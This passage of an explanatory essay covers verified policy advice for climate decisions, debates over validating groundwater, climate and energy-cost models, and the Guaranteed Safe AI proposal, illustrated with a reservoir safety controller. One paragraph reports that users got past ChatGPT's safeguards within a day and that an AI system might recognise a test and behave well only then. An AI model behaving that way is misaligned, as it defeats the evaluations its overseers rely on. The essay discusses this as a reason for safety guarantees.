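The emissions example also includes a trade-off between its goals, although not one expressed in money. A decade that ends with a strong economy in a committed world has a value of zero, the same as one in which both goals fail.

Suppose instead that each goal earns its own reward. In the table above, starting the transition raises the chance of an uncommitted world by 0.16 and lowers the chance of a strong economy by 0.32. Over one decade, starting is therefore better only if an uncommitted world is worth more than twice as much as a strong economy. A minister can dispute that ratio more easily than a reward function written in Idris.

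### A shortlist instead of an answer

An adviser can also decline to decide how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. The options that no other option dominates are called Pareto optimal. Jansson and colleagues recommend giving decision makers this shortlist instead of a single optimum.

In the emissions example, starting and delaying are both on the shortlist because each is better for one goal. Suppose there were also a badly planned transition with a 0.70 chance of an uncommitted world and a 0.60 chance of a strong economy. The adviser could rule it out without knowing anyone's priorities, because delaying is better for both goals.

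A slow transition with chances of 0.78 and 0.45 would stay on the shortlist, but no exchange rate between the two goals would make it the best option. If an uncommitted world is worth more than twice as much as a strong economy, starting has the highest total, and if it is worth less than twice as much, delaying does. At exactly two to one, starting and delaying tie, and both are ahead of the slow transition. An adviser who reported only the best option at each exchange rate would never mention this compromise, although some governments might prefer it.

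The program that finds the shortlist checks each option in turn. It discards a new option if one already on the list dominates it. Otherwise it adds the new option and removes any that the new one dominates. If a quantity such as the amount of neon can take any value, the program can only examine a sample. A single simulation of the fusion reactor takes about six minutes on an ordinary computer, so 250,000 of them would take nearly three years. On a standard test problem, Jansson and colleagues obtained a comparable shortlist with a tenth as many evaluations by searching mainly near the best options found so far.

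A shortlist best suits a dispute about goals, but it does not yet have the machine-checked proof that the 2023 paper calls for. The verified theory of optimal policies requires a way to rank any two values, and two options on a shortlist have no such ranking. Jansson and colleagues tested their programs on random cases and left a formal proof to later work.

The shortlist also leaves the final choice to the decision maker and may be long if there are many goals. A government that picks "start" in the one-decade example implicitly values an uncommitted world at least twice as highly as a strong economy. Before the adviser can compile the list, someone has to decide which goals count and how to measure each one.

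### Avoiding harm instead of maximising reward

Botta and colleagues called the need for a reward function the major weakness of their 2017 theory. In climate research, they argue, it is not very hard to specify the states, the options and the transition function, but there are practical and ethical objections to deriving rewards from costs and benefits. They propose to ask instead which harmful states a decision maker can avoid. An avoidable state, as defined at the beginning, must have an alternative that is both reachable and viable:

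- A state is reachable from the present state if some series of choices could lead there, with luck where chance plays a part.
- Every state is viable for zero steps. It is viable for *n* + 1 steps if it has an option whose possible results are all viable for *n* steps.

The condition on viability prevents a decision maker from escaping one harm by moving into a dead end, where no further decisions are possible.

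If there are finitely many states and options, a computer can work backwards to find the viable states and forwards to find the reachable ones, and then look for an alternative. To do this, it must be able to list the possible results of each choice and tell whether two states are the same. Telling whether two states are the same may be impossible if, for example, each state is a continuous temperature curve, because no general procedure can decide whether two such curves are equal.

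The definition gives some unhelpful answers in the emissions example. It considers each state separately, so a committed world with a strong economy counts as avoidable merely because a committed world with a weak economy is also reachable. A government would want to avoid every committed state. Viability does not help here, because every state in the example has at least one option and is therefore viable for any number of steps. It indicates only whether people can go on making decisions, not how well they live.

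Even if the definition is extended to groups of states, a yes or no answer doesn't show how likely the harmful states are to be avoided. Commitment over seven decades counts as avoidable because the world may be lucky. Under the 2023 study's probabilities, the world stays uncommitted with probability 0.47 if the decision is always to start, and 0.10 if it is always to delay. Botta and colleagues mention the remedy of requiring a policy sequence to avoid the harmful states with a probability above some threshold, but someone then has to choose that threshold.

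People must still make other value judgements, such as which states are harmful and how many further steps an alternative must allow. The 2017 paper says that it would be foolish to reject policies that provably avoid the harmful states at "low" cost, but deciding what counts as low again requires an exchange rate. The paper also suggests ranking states by how many alternatives they have, so that policies can concentrate on harms that are easy to avoid. This ranking depends on how the modeller divides up the states. Splitting one uncommitted state into ten income brackets would create ten alternatives to commitment without making commitment any easier to avoid.

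Avoidability therefore still uses rewards, but simpler ones. An adviser can give a reward of 0 to the states to be avoided and 1 to all others, then use backward induction as before. The 2023 study did this. This helps because people may be able to agree on a limit when they cannot agree on how much each outcome is worth. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below two degrees without agreeing on what each tenth of a degree was worth.

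### Fairness between generations

A limit of this kind doesn't address how the burden is shared between generations. Botta and colleagues point out that nothing in their goal stops the best policies from leaving later generations with fewer options, or with more critical decisions, than the present generation has. In their example, a decision to start the transition leaves the next generation with no choice nine times in ten. Depending on what fairness requires, this may be unfair because it takes away a choice, or fair because it spares people a dangerous one.

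In principle, a modeller could add fairness to the goal by specifying which states count as fair, but people would first have to agree on which states those are. Botta and colleagues concede that reaching such an agreement is a problem that "has no technical solution", a phrase they borrow from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. They add that neither verified decision making nor any of its alternatives, including cost-benefit analysis and multi-objective methods, can avoid this problem.

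## What evidence can say about a model of the far future

A proof of optimality takes the transition function as given. In the emissions example, this includes the assumption that a first decade without a transition carries a 0.3 risk of committing the world to severe impacts. Nobody can test the advice by waiting for its results, but evidence can still bear on the 0.3. If the figure came from a climate model, it depends on how carbon dioxide absorbs heat and how fast the oceans warm, which scientists can check now. Since the early 1990s, starting with groundwater models, Earth scientists and philosophers have argued about how much such checks are worth for decisions with effects centuries away.

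### Open systems

In the 1980s the American government was considering burying nuclear waste in Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and needed models of how water might carry radioactive material out of the mountain. The Department of Energy required modellers to "validate" these models, which it defined as determining that a model reflects how the real world behaves. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can do this for a natural system.

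"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" starts by distinguishing closed systems from open ones. A mathematical proof is closed because its symbols mean only what they are defined to mean. An example of an open system is the everyday statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains but the speaker goes out because their mother has died, the statement was still honest, but it was incomplete.

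A groundwater model also has gaps, because it requires values for how easily water flows through the rock everywhere in a region, and geologists can measure this only in a few drill holes. Measuring it everywhere would require digging up the region. The samples are also far smaller than the blocks of rock in the model, which may be kilometres across. Modellers fill these gaps with assumptions, and when a prediction fails, they often cannot tell which assumption was wrong.

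A successful prediction is also hard to interpret. Someone who plans to stay home and revise a paper if it rains may also be home revising it on a sunny day. Similarly, a correct prediction does not show that a model is true, because two different models can fit the same data and two errors in one model can cancel. Oreskes and her co-authors therefore count a successful prediction only as confirmation, which grows stronger with the number and variety of successes. They use "verification" to mean demonstrating that a model is true. They accept that mathematicians can verify the purely mathematical parts of a model, so they do not object to formal verification.

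Oreskes and colleagues also criticised a common test, in which hydrologists adjust a model to fit the first part of a record and check it against the rest. They say the check almost always fails at first, and the hydrologists adjust the model again. By then the hydrologists have used the whole record for fitting and have no data left to test the model.

Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, argued that a model is a scientific hypothesis, which people can test and refute but never validate. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, added that the public takes "validated" to mean "correct", whatever caveats the modellers attach. The US Geological Survey asked its staff to adopt their vocabulary, although its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) noted that changing terms does not change how much confidence a model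 deserves.

Some evidence supported this worry. Hydrologists sometimes compare an old groundwater model's predictions with what happened years later. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five such studies, in which none of the models had predicted accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood how the system worked, or the system had changed unexpectedly. In several cases they had fitted the model to a record too short to show the normal range of conditions. Five studies is a small sample, but the result is poor for a kind of model that people were using to argue that waste would be safe for thousands of years.

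The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and his colleagues thought this scepticism excessive, in a dispute that *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (Andréassian, 2023) reviewed thirty years later. They replied that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass, which nobody expects to fail, and on Darcy's law, an observed relation between pressure and flow that holds in a huge number of cases. They added that the layout and properties of the rock remain uncertain, so modellers should keep testing their models on data they did not use for fitting. Konikow and Bredehoeft agreed that checking old predictions was useful. The two sides largely agreed about which tests to run, but disagreed about what a modeller may claim when a model passes them.

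Andréassian also describes a stricter set of tests that the hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed in 1986. In one, the modeller fits a model of a river to wet years and tests it on dry ones. In the hardest, the modeller tests it on dry years from a neighbouring river. A model that works only in years like those it was fitted to is of little use in a changed climate.

### Adequate for what?

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, thinks that Oreskes and her co-authors chose the wrong hypothesis to confirm. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, which is close to validation as defined at the beginning. Modellers already know that a climate model is false as a complete description of the Earth, because they simplified it deliberately. If they treat a good match with observations as support for the model in general, they may trust it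 on matters where the simplifications do harm.

She calls a model adequate on one occasion if its users achieve their purpose that time, even by luck. She calls it adequate for a type of use if they are very likely to achieve their purpose whenever they use the model in a certain way and in certain conditions. One of her examples is a model that forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea will rise above dangerous levels on parts of the American coast in the next 48 hours. Each hurricane tests the model again, so after enough storms the forecasters will know how reliable it is.

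Parker also discusses a case with a longer horizon. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built a simplified model of the Rhine delta in 2014 to screen and rank Dutch water policies up to the end of the century. They checked whether the model correctly showed in which past years certain lakes had risen or fallen beyond the levels where serious damage starts. They also asked experts and others with a stake in the delta whether the modelled effects of changing the dikes looked plausible. The model passed, though Parker notes that the team did not explain why these tests together were enough.

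Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to the idea of adequacy for a purpose in 1994. A group working on Yucca Mountain had said its models needed to be adequate only for showing compliance with federal regulations, but that leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate. Parker's account does not remove this difficulty, because someone still has to choose the purpose.

When a model is used for policy advice, the decision problem can help determine how accurate the model must be. In the two-step problem, acting first is best as long as the probability that the world stays uncommitted after a delay is below about 0.777. A climate model that can show the probability is below this threshold is good enough for the first decision, even if it cannot distinguish 0.60 from 0.70.

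### A purpose two hundred years away

Suppose a government asks whether a certain path of emissions would warm the world by more than three degrees by 2225. To check directly whether a model is reliable for such questions, scientists would need many 200-year projections whose end dates have passed, and there are none. They could test this one projection by waiting until 2225, but only if the world followed that path. Governments usually ask about several paths, and at most one of them will occur.

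Modellers can only test a model of the far future indirectly, by checking how well it does at another task. They then need an argument that success at that task carries over to the far future, and the argument gets weaker as the conditions become less alike. One reason is that an error too small to notice in the existing record may grow. Suppose that thawing soil now contributes a hundredth of a degree to global warming, and that this contribution doubles every 25 years. A model without thawing soil would fit today's temperatures just as well. After 200 years, it would be wrong by more than 2.5 degrees. Few real processes grow so steadily for so long, but a good fit to the past does not rule out this kind of error.

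Parker accepts that it is often unclear whether climate models can predict long-term changes to within a stated margin. The philosopher Joel Katzav suggests that scientists should instead ask whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that nobody has a good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that this is still asking whether the model is adequate for a purpose, though an easier one.

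This reply saves her account by giving the model an easier purpose, but a list of possibilities has no probabilities, so an adviser can no longer use the weighted average as the measure. If they use the worst case instead, the recommendation in the two-step problem changes from acting to delaying, as the section on disputed goals showed, even though nobody has learned anything new about the climate.

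In its recent reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has usually fitted a bell curve to the results of several dozen models and taken the range that covers the central 90%. Because the models share limitations, it calls this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. In *Climate Science*, Parker (2024) notes that a critic could ask why the IPCC lowers its confidence by one step instead of two. Even so, a rough probability like this may be enough to show an adviser that one option is better than another.

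### Tests of the parts

Scientists can test some parts of a climate model almost as an engineer tests a component. Physicists have measured in laboratories how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Nobody has a reason to think this will change by 2225, so the length of the forecast hardly matters for this part of the model.

Clouds are much harder, because most of them are smaller than a global model's grid squares. Modellers replace them with formulas that contain adjustable numbers. Testing one formula on its own can mislead, because it may do badly alone but have errors that another part of the model offsets, or it may do well alone and badly in combination with the rest.

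Occasionally a natural event tests several parts of a model together. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put a haze of fine droplets into the upper atmosphere. The following January, James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues published a forecast that the haze would cool the world by about half a degree by late 1992, and it did. Cooler air normally holds less water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and this strengthens the cooling. When Brian Soden and colleagues (2002) repeated the calculation without this mechanism in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, their model cooled too little.

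The same mechanism strengthens warming, so the eruption provided evidence about the future, although its effects lasted only two or three years. The forecast was also published before the result was known. But the haze cleared before the deep ocean or the ice sheets could respond much, and their responses will matter a good deal over two centuries.

### Seventeen old projections

A hindcast covers a longer period than an eruption, but the modellers already know the outcome. Even if they do not set out to match the temperature record, they may keep adjusting a cloud formula until the simulated twentieth century looks right. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, avoided this problem by comparing projections published between 1970 and 2001 with what happened afterwards, up to 2017 at the latest.

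They found 17 projections that gave both future temperatures and the future carbon dioxide concentrations they were based on. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates of warming included zero. Ten were consistent. Of the other seven, four had projected too much warming and three too little.

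A climate projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each projection gave per unit of extra heating from human activity, and compared this with the observed ratio. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of these had failed the first test, and one projection that had passed it failed this one.

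Hansen's 1988 projections, presented to the US Senate that year, illustrate the effect of the correction. The middle scenario, which he considered perhaps the most plausible, projected about 54% more warming than was observed. It also assumed that the extra heating would grow 27% faster than it did, mostly because it overestimated methane and refrigerant gases. If warming is proportional to heating, correcting for this leaves an excess of about 21% (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21) that could be due to the model's physics. That excess is within the uncertainty of the observations.

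Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a projection no better than assuming no change in temperature. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so the typical error was about a third of the warming that occurred. They find the skill of the 1970s models particularly impressive, because there was little evidence of warming at the time and people thought the world had been cooling.

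The corrected comparison is relevant to advice, even though a government has to live in the real climate. A transition function is also conditional, and an adviser mainly needs to know whether the model gets the consequences of each option right. How much people will actually emit is a separate assumption, and the old projections were less accurate about it. Most of them overestimated the future concentration of carbon dioxide.

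The same record includes a clear example of the cancelling errors that Oreskes and her co-authors warned about. Several projections from the 1970s ignored the delay in warming that occurs because the oceans absorb heat. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The first error made them too warm and the second too cool. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was the one that passed the test of its temperatures, with a score of 0.91, but failed once the comparison allowed for the missing gases, with a score of 0.41.

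RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, including one of the study's authors, concluded that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". The evidence supports this for average global temperature over a few decades. IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart in its 2021 report, compares some of the same projections with temperatures up to 2020. But the study covers periods of only 16 to 40 years, and some of its 17 projections come from the same model under different assumptions about emissions. A test over a short period is also easier to pass, because natural variation in the weather leaves room for a wide range of trends.

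### When models agree

Modelling centres around the world run the same scenarios and pool the results. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet explains when agreement among nearly all their models, for example on drier summers in a region, would be strong evidence. If 25 voters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. That falls to about 15% if each voter has only a 40% chance, and adding more voters lowers it further.

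Climate models are not independent of one another. Modelling centres use the same physical theories and often share code, and some contribute several versions of one model. Parker reports estimates that a large collection of models may contain the equivalent of only a dozen or so independent ones. She adds that widespread agreement is still informative, because models that were right about half the time would seldom agree on question after question. Consistent agreement therefore suggests that the models are either very good or very bad at that kind of question, and other evidence is needed to tell which.

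*Observed Humidity Trends in Dry Regions Contradict Climate Models* (Isla Simpson and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent case in which models agree but appear to be wrong. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, and in the model runs the study examined, the amount over the world's dry regions increased over the past four decades. In the observations it did not increase. Someone who advises a dry country on its fire risk should give the models' agreement on humidity little weight, however well the same models have done on global temperature.

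Many of the models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report projected much more warming than earlier ones, and scientists called them the "hot models". By the usual measures, which average a model's performance over many variables, they were as good as the others or better. Researchers then ran narrower tests. Many of the hot models did badly on one that compared each model with the temperature trend from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases were changing much more than other influences on the climate.

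The IPCC then relied on studies that gave these models less weight or none, instead of treating all models equally, as it had before. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) notes that scientists did this for future warming but not for some other variables, which is what Parker's view would recommend. A weakness is that researchers examined these models more closely because their results were surprising, so a model with a hidden fault but an expected result would have received less scrutiny.

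Evidence from the distant past strengthened the case against one of the hot models, an American model, CESM2, that had reproduced the twentieth-century climate well. About 50 million years ago, in the early Eocene, the Earth was much warmer than it is now and had far more carbon dioxide in the air. Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner (2020), in *High Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Model Not Supported by Paleoclimate*, ran CESM2 under those conditions. Simulated temperatures on tropical land rose above 55°C, too hot for plants to photosynthesise, although fossils show that rainforest grew there. In a later run for the last ice age, the model produced a climate about 11 degrees colder than the pre-industrial one, while most reconstructions give about six. The researchers traced much of the error to how the model handled ice particles in clouds.

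Comparing climate models with ancient climates is the closest thing to a test outside the range of modern experience, and it revealed a fault that a century of thermometer readings had not. But geologists have to infer Eocene temperatures from the chemistry of shells and the shapes of leaves, the amount of carbon dioxide is also uncertain, and the continents were in different places. Once modellers start adjusting their models to fit the ice age, it will no longer be an independent test.

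### The price of solar power

The emissions example also contains economic assumptions, such as a 0.7 probability that a transition turns a strong economy weak. Advisers who want such figures from a model generally use an integrated assessment model, which combines models of the economy and the energy system with a simplified climate model. Integrated assessment models also have a track record, part of which is very poor.

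Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how quickly the cost of installing solar panels would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate, so by 2020 it was roughly a quarter of the average projection.

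The teams call their results projections rather than forecasts because the models show what would happen under given assumptions. Way and colleagues agree that treating the figures as forecasts would have been a bad idea. But governments use these models to estimate what a climate policy would cost, and a fourfold error in the price of a main technology matters for that purpose even if the results are only projections.

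The modellers could see what caused the error. Many of these models include Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time its total past production doubles. In a model that takes future costs into account, this creates a loop. Building solar panels makes them cheaper, which makes it worth building more, and the model adds panels faster than factories could make them. Modellers prevent this by limiting how fast a technology can grow or by setting a floor on its cost. Real costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for cost floors, and they note that such limits always push the results towards expensive clean energy.

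A critic should allow for the number of panels actually installed, to be as fair to the economists as Hausfather and colleagues were to the physicists. The world's solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 700 in 2020, a little over four doublings. If costs fell by a typical 20% per doubling, they would have dropped by about 60% over the decade. A team that knew the future number of panels could therefore have accounted for much of the fall in cost, but not all of it.

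Way and colleagues use Wright's law without setting a minimum cost, and attach a range of error to each forecast. Earlier studies had tested this method on 50 technologies by making about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, for up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at the time. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. When Way and colleagues applied it to solar, wind and batteries, most of the later costs fell within the 95% range. The forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the record was short and erratic.

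This is a much better record, but the tests have limits. The method requires an estimate of how much of each technology people will build, and these tests used the true figures. The tests also stop at 20 years. They include only technologies with a long series of prices, so ones that failed early are probably missing. Ajay Gambhir, an energy economist, told Quartz that forecasters avoid predicting dramatic falls for fear of being laughed at, but he warned that solar prices might still stop falling. They rose slightly in early 2021 when a raw material became scarce.

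*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a later doctoral thesis whose supervisors included two of Way's co-authors, is consistent with the earlier work. It starts from the finding that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions. It also identifies biases in the usual way of fitting S-curves, which describe how a technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up.

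### Why the physics earned more trust

Given these records, an adviser has better reason to trust a model's projections of how the Earth warms than its projections of what a transition will cost, mainly because physical relations stay the same. Carbon dioxide absorbed heat in the Eocene just as it does in a laboratory today, so evidence from either bears on warming in 2225. The price of a solar panel depends on subsidies in Germany and factories in China, and the geological record contains no evidence about these. People can also respond to an economic forecast in ways that change the outcome, while a climate forecast has no effect on how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

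Even in the old climate projections, the human part was weaker than the physics, since most of the failures disappeared when Hausfather and colleagues corrected for emissions. But reliability also varies within physics and within economics. Climate models got the humidity of dry regions wrong, and Way and colleagues found that integrated assessment models did better on fossil fuels and other mature technologies.

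The damage function, which turns a rise in temperature into a loss of income, is probably the part of these models with the least evidence. In the 2016 version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model, the loss is 0.236% of world output multiplied by the square of the warming. This gives about 2% at three degrees and 8.5% at six. No modern economy has experienced a world six degrees warmer, so the 8.5% figure depends almost entirely on the choice to square the warming. The 2023 version raised the coefficient by nearly half.

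Economists have tried to replace such formulas with statistics on how regional incomes have responded to the weather. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change*, used data from more than 1,600 regions and projected very large losses, which a network of central banks adopted for its scenarios. Other economists then found that the data for Uzbekistan were faulty, and that excluding the country reduced the projected loss at the end of the century under high emissions from 62% to 23%. *Nature* published the criticism in August 2025, and the authors retracted the paper that December. The episode shows that people can find errors in such work without waiting for 2100, and that a figure many institutions were already using rested on little data.

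An adviser who relies on such models can get a recommendation wrong even if the climate physics is right. In the emissions example, delay is better over a single decade only because the example assumes that a transition weakens the economy. If the risk of a downturn were 0.3 for both choices, starting the transition would be better even over one decade, by 0.616 to 0.504.

### Models trained on past weather

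Since about 2022, researchers have built weather models from neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. A typical one learns from several decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours later. It can forecast the next ten days very quickly by feeding each prediction back in, and the best now match or beat conventional models. If they could simulate decades, they would produce climate projections with far less computing. But a conventional model contains equations for the conservation of energy and the motion of air, which will still hold in a warmer world, whereas a network may have learned rules that hold only in the climate of its examples.

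Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, tested this by starting three such models from the weather of a simulated world 2.9 degrees warmer. The forecasts were still skilful, so the networks had learned something that carries over to a warmer climate. But in two of the three models, the forecasts drifted back towards the cooler climate of the training data. This drift would ruin a forecast for the next century, though it does little harm to one for next week.

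NeuralGCM, a model from Google that combines a neural network with some of the conventional equations, can simulate decades of the present climate. Its developers reported in 2024 that it does not extend to substantially different future climates.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, removed every strong tropical cyclone from a weather model's training data, then tested it on the strongest kind. Its forecasts of these storms were always too weak. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast them there, because its training data included similar storms from elsewhere. A network can apparently apply what it learned in one place to another, but it needs similar examples to learn from, and the weather records of the last century contain none from a world four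 degrees warmer.

The examples can come from a conventional climate model instead. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2025) trained ACE2-SOM, a network joined to a simple model of the upper ocean, on such a model's simulations of climates that had settled at several concentrations of carbon dioxide, up to four times a baseline level. It then gave accurate patterns of temperature and rainfall at three times the baseline, a concentration that was not in the training data. Because that concentration lies between others that were, the test was of interpolation rather than extrapolation.

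A harder test quadrupled the carbon dioxide suddenly. In a conventional model, the air then takes years to warm because the ocean slows the warming. In ACE2-SOM, the atmosphere jumped almost at once to the state the network had learned for the higher concentration, which broke the conservation of energy. The network had learned what each climate looks like but not how one changes into another, which is what a transition function needs.

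*The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network with about 100 million parameters against a simple method that scales a fixed map of changes up or down with global temperature. On a standard benchmark, the simple method was more accurate for three of the four variables, including temperature and rainfall.

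A network trained on a conventional model also learns that model's mistakes. If it had been trained on CESM2, it would have learned the faulty clouds, and its agreement with CESM2 would have been no evidence that either was right. For now, such networks are most useful to an adviser for approximating thousands of runs of a trusted model with little computation, for example to estimate how often the world ends up committed under each option. The adviser still needs independent reasons to trust the original model.

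## Guarantees for AI systems that rest on a model of the world

A neural network that imitates a climate model only supplies an adviser with figures, but other AI systems give the advice themselves, for example on how much water to release from a dam. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that such systems should come with a guarantee wherever a failure would be very harmful. Developers need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

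Dalrymple and his co-authors think that tests alone cannot provide such a guarantee. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only then. Conditions can also change after testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the test supports that figure with only 63% confidence, and at 95% confidence the upper limit is three failures per million miles.

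### A reservoir above a town

Suppose an AI system recommends each morning how much water to release from a reservoir above a town. It weighs weather forecasts, electricity prices and farmers' needs in a way that nobody fully understands. The reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres. Volumes below are in millions of cubic metres.

In the world model, the storage at the end of a day is the storage at the start, plus the inflow, minus the release. Hydrologists estimate that the inflow is at most 10 on an ordinary day and 30 on a storm day, and that the probability of a storm on any day is at most 0.01, whatever the weather on earlier days. The specification is that no release exceeds 12, the most that can flow past the town safely, and that the chance of an overflow in the next seven days is at most 1 in 10,000.

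Proving anything about the AI system itself would be very hard, so the operators put a small program between it and the gates. The program accepts a recommended release of up to 12 if that would leave storage at 60 or less at the end of an ordinary day. Otherwise it sets the release to 12.

If the week starts with at most 60 in storage, ordinary days cannot push the level above 60. A storm brings at most 20 more than an ordinary day, so the first one leaves at most 80. From then on the program releases 12 a day until the level is back to normal, and each ordinary day lowers it by at least 2. A second storm adds at most 30 − 12, or 18, which makes 98. An overflow therefore takes at least three storm days in a week. The probability of three or more is at most

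Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁷⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 3 to 7,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of seven. The sum is about 0.000034, or 1 in 29,000, which meets the specification. The proof would also hold for an AI system that picked its recommendations at random.

Written out in full, the guarantee is that the reservoir will overflow in the next seven days with a probability of at most 1 in 29,000, provided that:

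- the storage today is 60 or less, and the gauge is right every morning;
- the inflow is at most 10 on ordinary days and 30 on storm days;
- the probability of a storm is at most 0.01 each day, whatever the weather on the days before;
- the gates work and can release 12 a day;
- nobody overrides the program;
- the program, the proof checker and the computers work correctly.

The town's safety also depends on the river's ability to carry a release of 12, which the proof takes for granted.

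Confirming the figure by watching the reservoir would take about 1,700 years without an overflow, but hydrologists can check its parts, such as the storm probability. If that probability is right, they should see at most three or four storm days in a typical year, and a year with twenty would be strong evidence against the model.

### The same form as verified policy advice

The parts of this guarantee correspond closely to those of the contract described at the beginning:

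| | Emissions example | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| What may follow a choice | Transition function | World model |
| What counts as good | Rewards and measure | Safety specification |
| What the proof establishes | No other sequence of policies has a higher value | The probability of an overflow stays below a limit |

Both guarantees hold only in the modelled world. One is that a policy is the best available, and the other is that it stays within a safety limit. The best available climate policy may still leave a high risk of commitment, and a perfectly safe release may waste water that farmers need. An adviser who wanted both guarantees could discard every policy that breaks the safety limit and prove that the recommended one is the best of those left.

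Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also includes the demanding condition that the world model should cover all potential future effects that matter for the specification, erring on the safe side if feasible. Engineers can at least attempt this for a reservoir over a single week, but the list of relevant effects has no obvious end for a decision on emissions.

### Whether the model covers the world

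Andrew Dickson argues in an essay that strong guarantees are out of reach for AI systems in the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers verified that the software was free of certain faults, but this did not guarantee that the lander would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson concludes that any proof will concern a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, mainly against his essay and one other critique.

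The reservoir model has a gap of this kind because it tracks the storage only at the end of each day. If a second storm drops all its rain in the morning, before the gates have released much, the storage could reach 80 + 30, or 110, and water would pour over the dam. Two storm days would then be enough for an overflow, and the chance of at least two in a week is about 1 in 490, twenty times what the specification allows.

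The reply is that a guarantee is about a model, but the model does not have to be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything the real system might do and usually for more. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. For the reservoir, the modellers could assume that each day's inflow arrives before any water leaves. The proof then works again if the program keeps the ordinary level at 50 million cubic metres instead of 60, because the first storm leaves at most 70 and the second raises the storage to at most 100. However, the town can then store 10 million cubic metres less.

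The same idea answers Dickson's objection that a guarantee needs detailed and complete data on the starting conditions. The proof for the reservoir needs only an upper limit on today's storage.

But a modeller can only allow for a gap that somebody has noticed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for property-based testing, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer people to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. One such question is "What if all the rain falls in the morning?", which nobody would have found by proving something about the model. But the operators could not have worked out from the question alone that they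 should lower the level to 50. Hatfield-Dodds still wants verification to be one method among several.

Some errors in the model have no affordable remedy. Storms tend to come in groups, so suppose the chance of a storm on the day after another storm is 0.3 instead of 0.01. The proven limit then rises from 1 in 29,000 to about 1 in 210. Even an empty reservoir would not meet the specification, because five storm days in a row could fill it, and the probability of such a run is about 1 in 4,000. The failed proof is still useful, because the town now knows that it needs a larger spillway or has to accept more risk.

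Machine-learning researchers use "world model" differently, to mean a representation of the environment that a system learns from data. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that these models predict well but usually lack the explicit assumptions, causal relations and operating limits that a safety argument needs. For example, the reservoir's past records show large releases when the water is high, because operators open the gates when it rains. A network could learn to predict the water level accurately from those records and still be wrong about what would happen if someone closed the gates.

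### Bounds, short horizons and backup controllers

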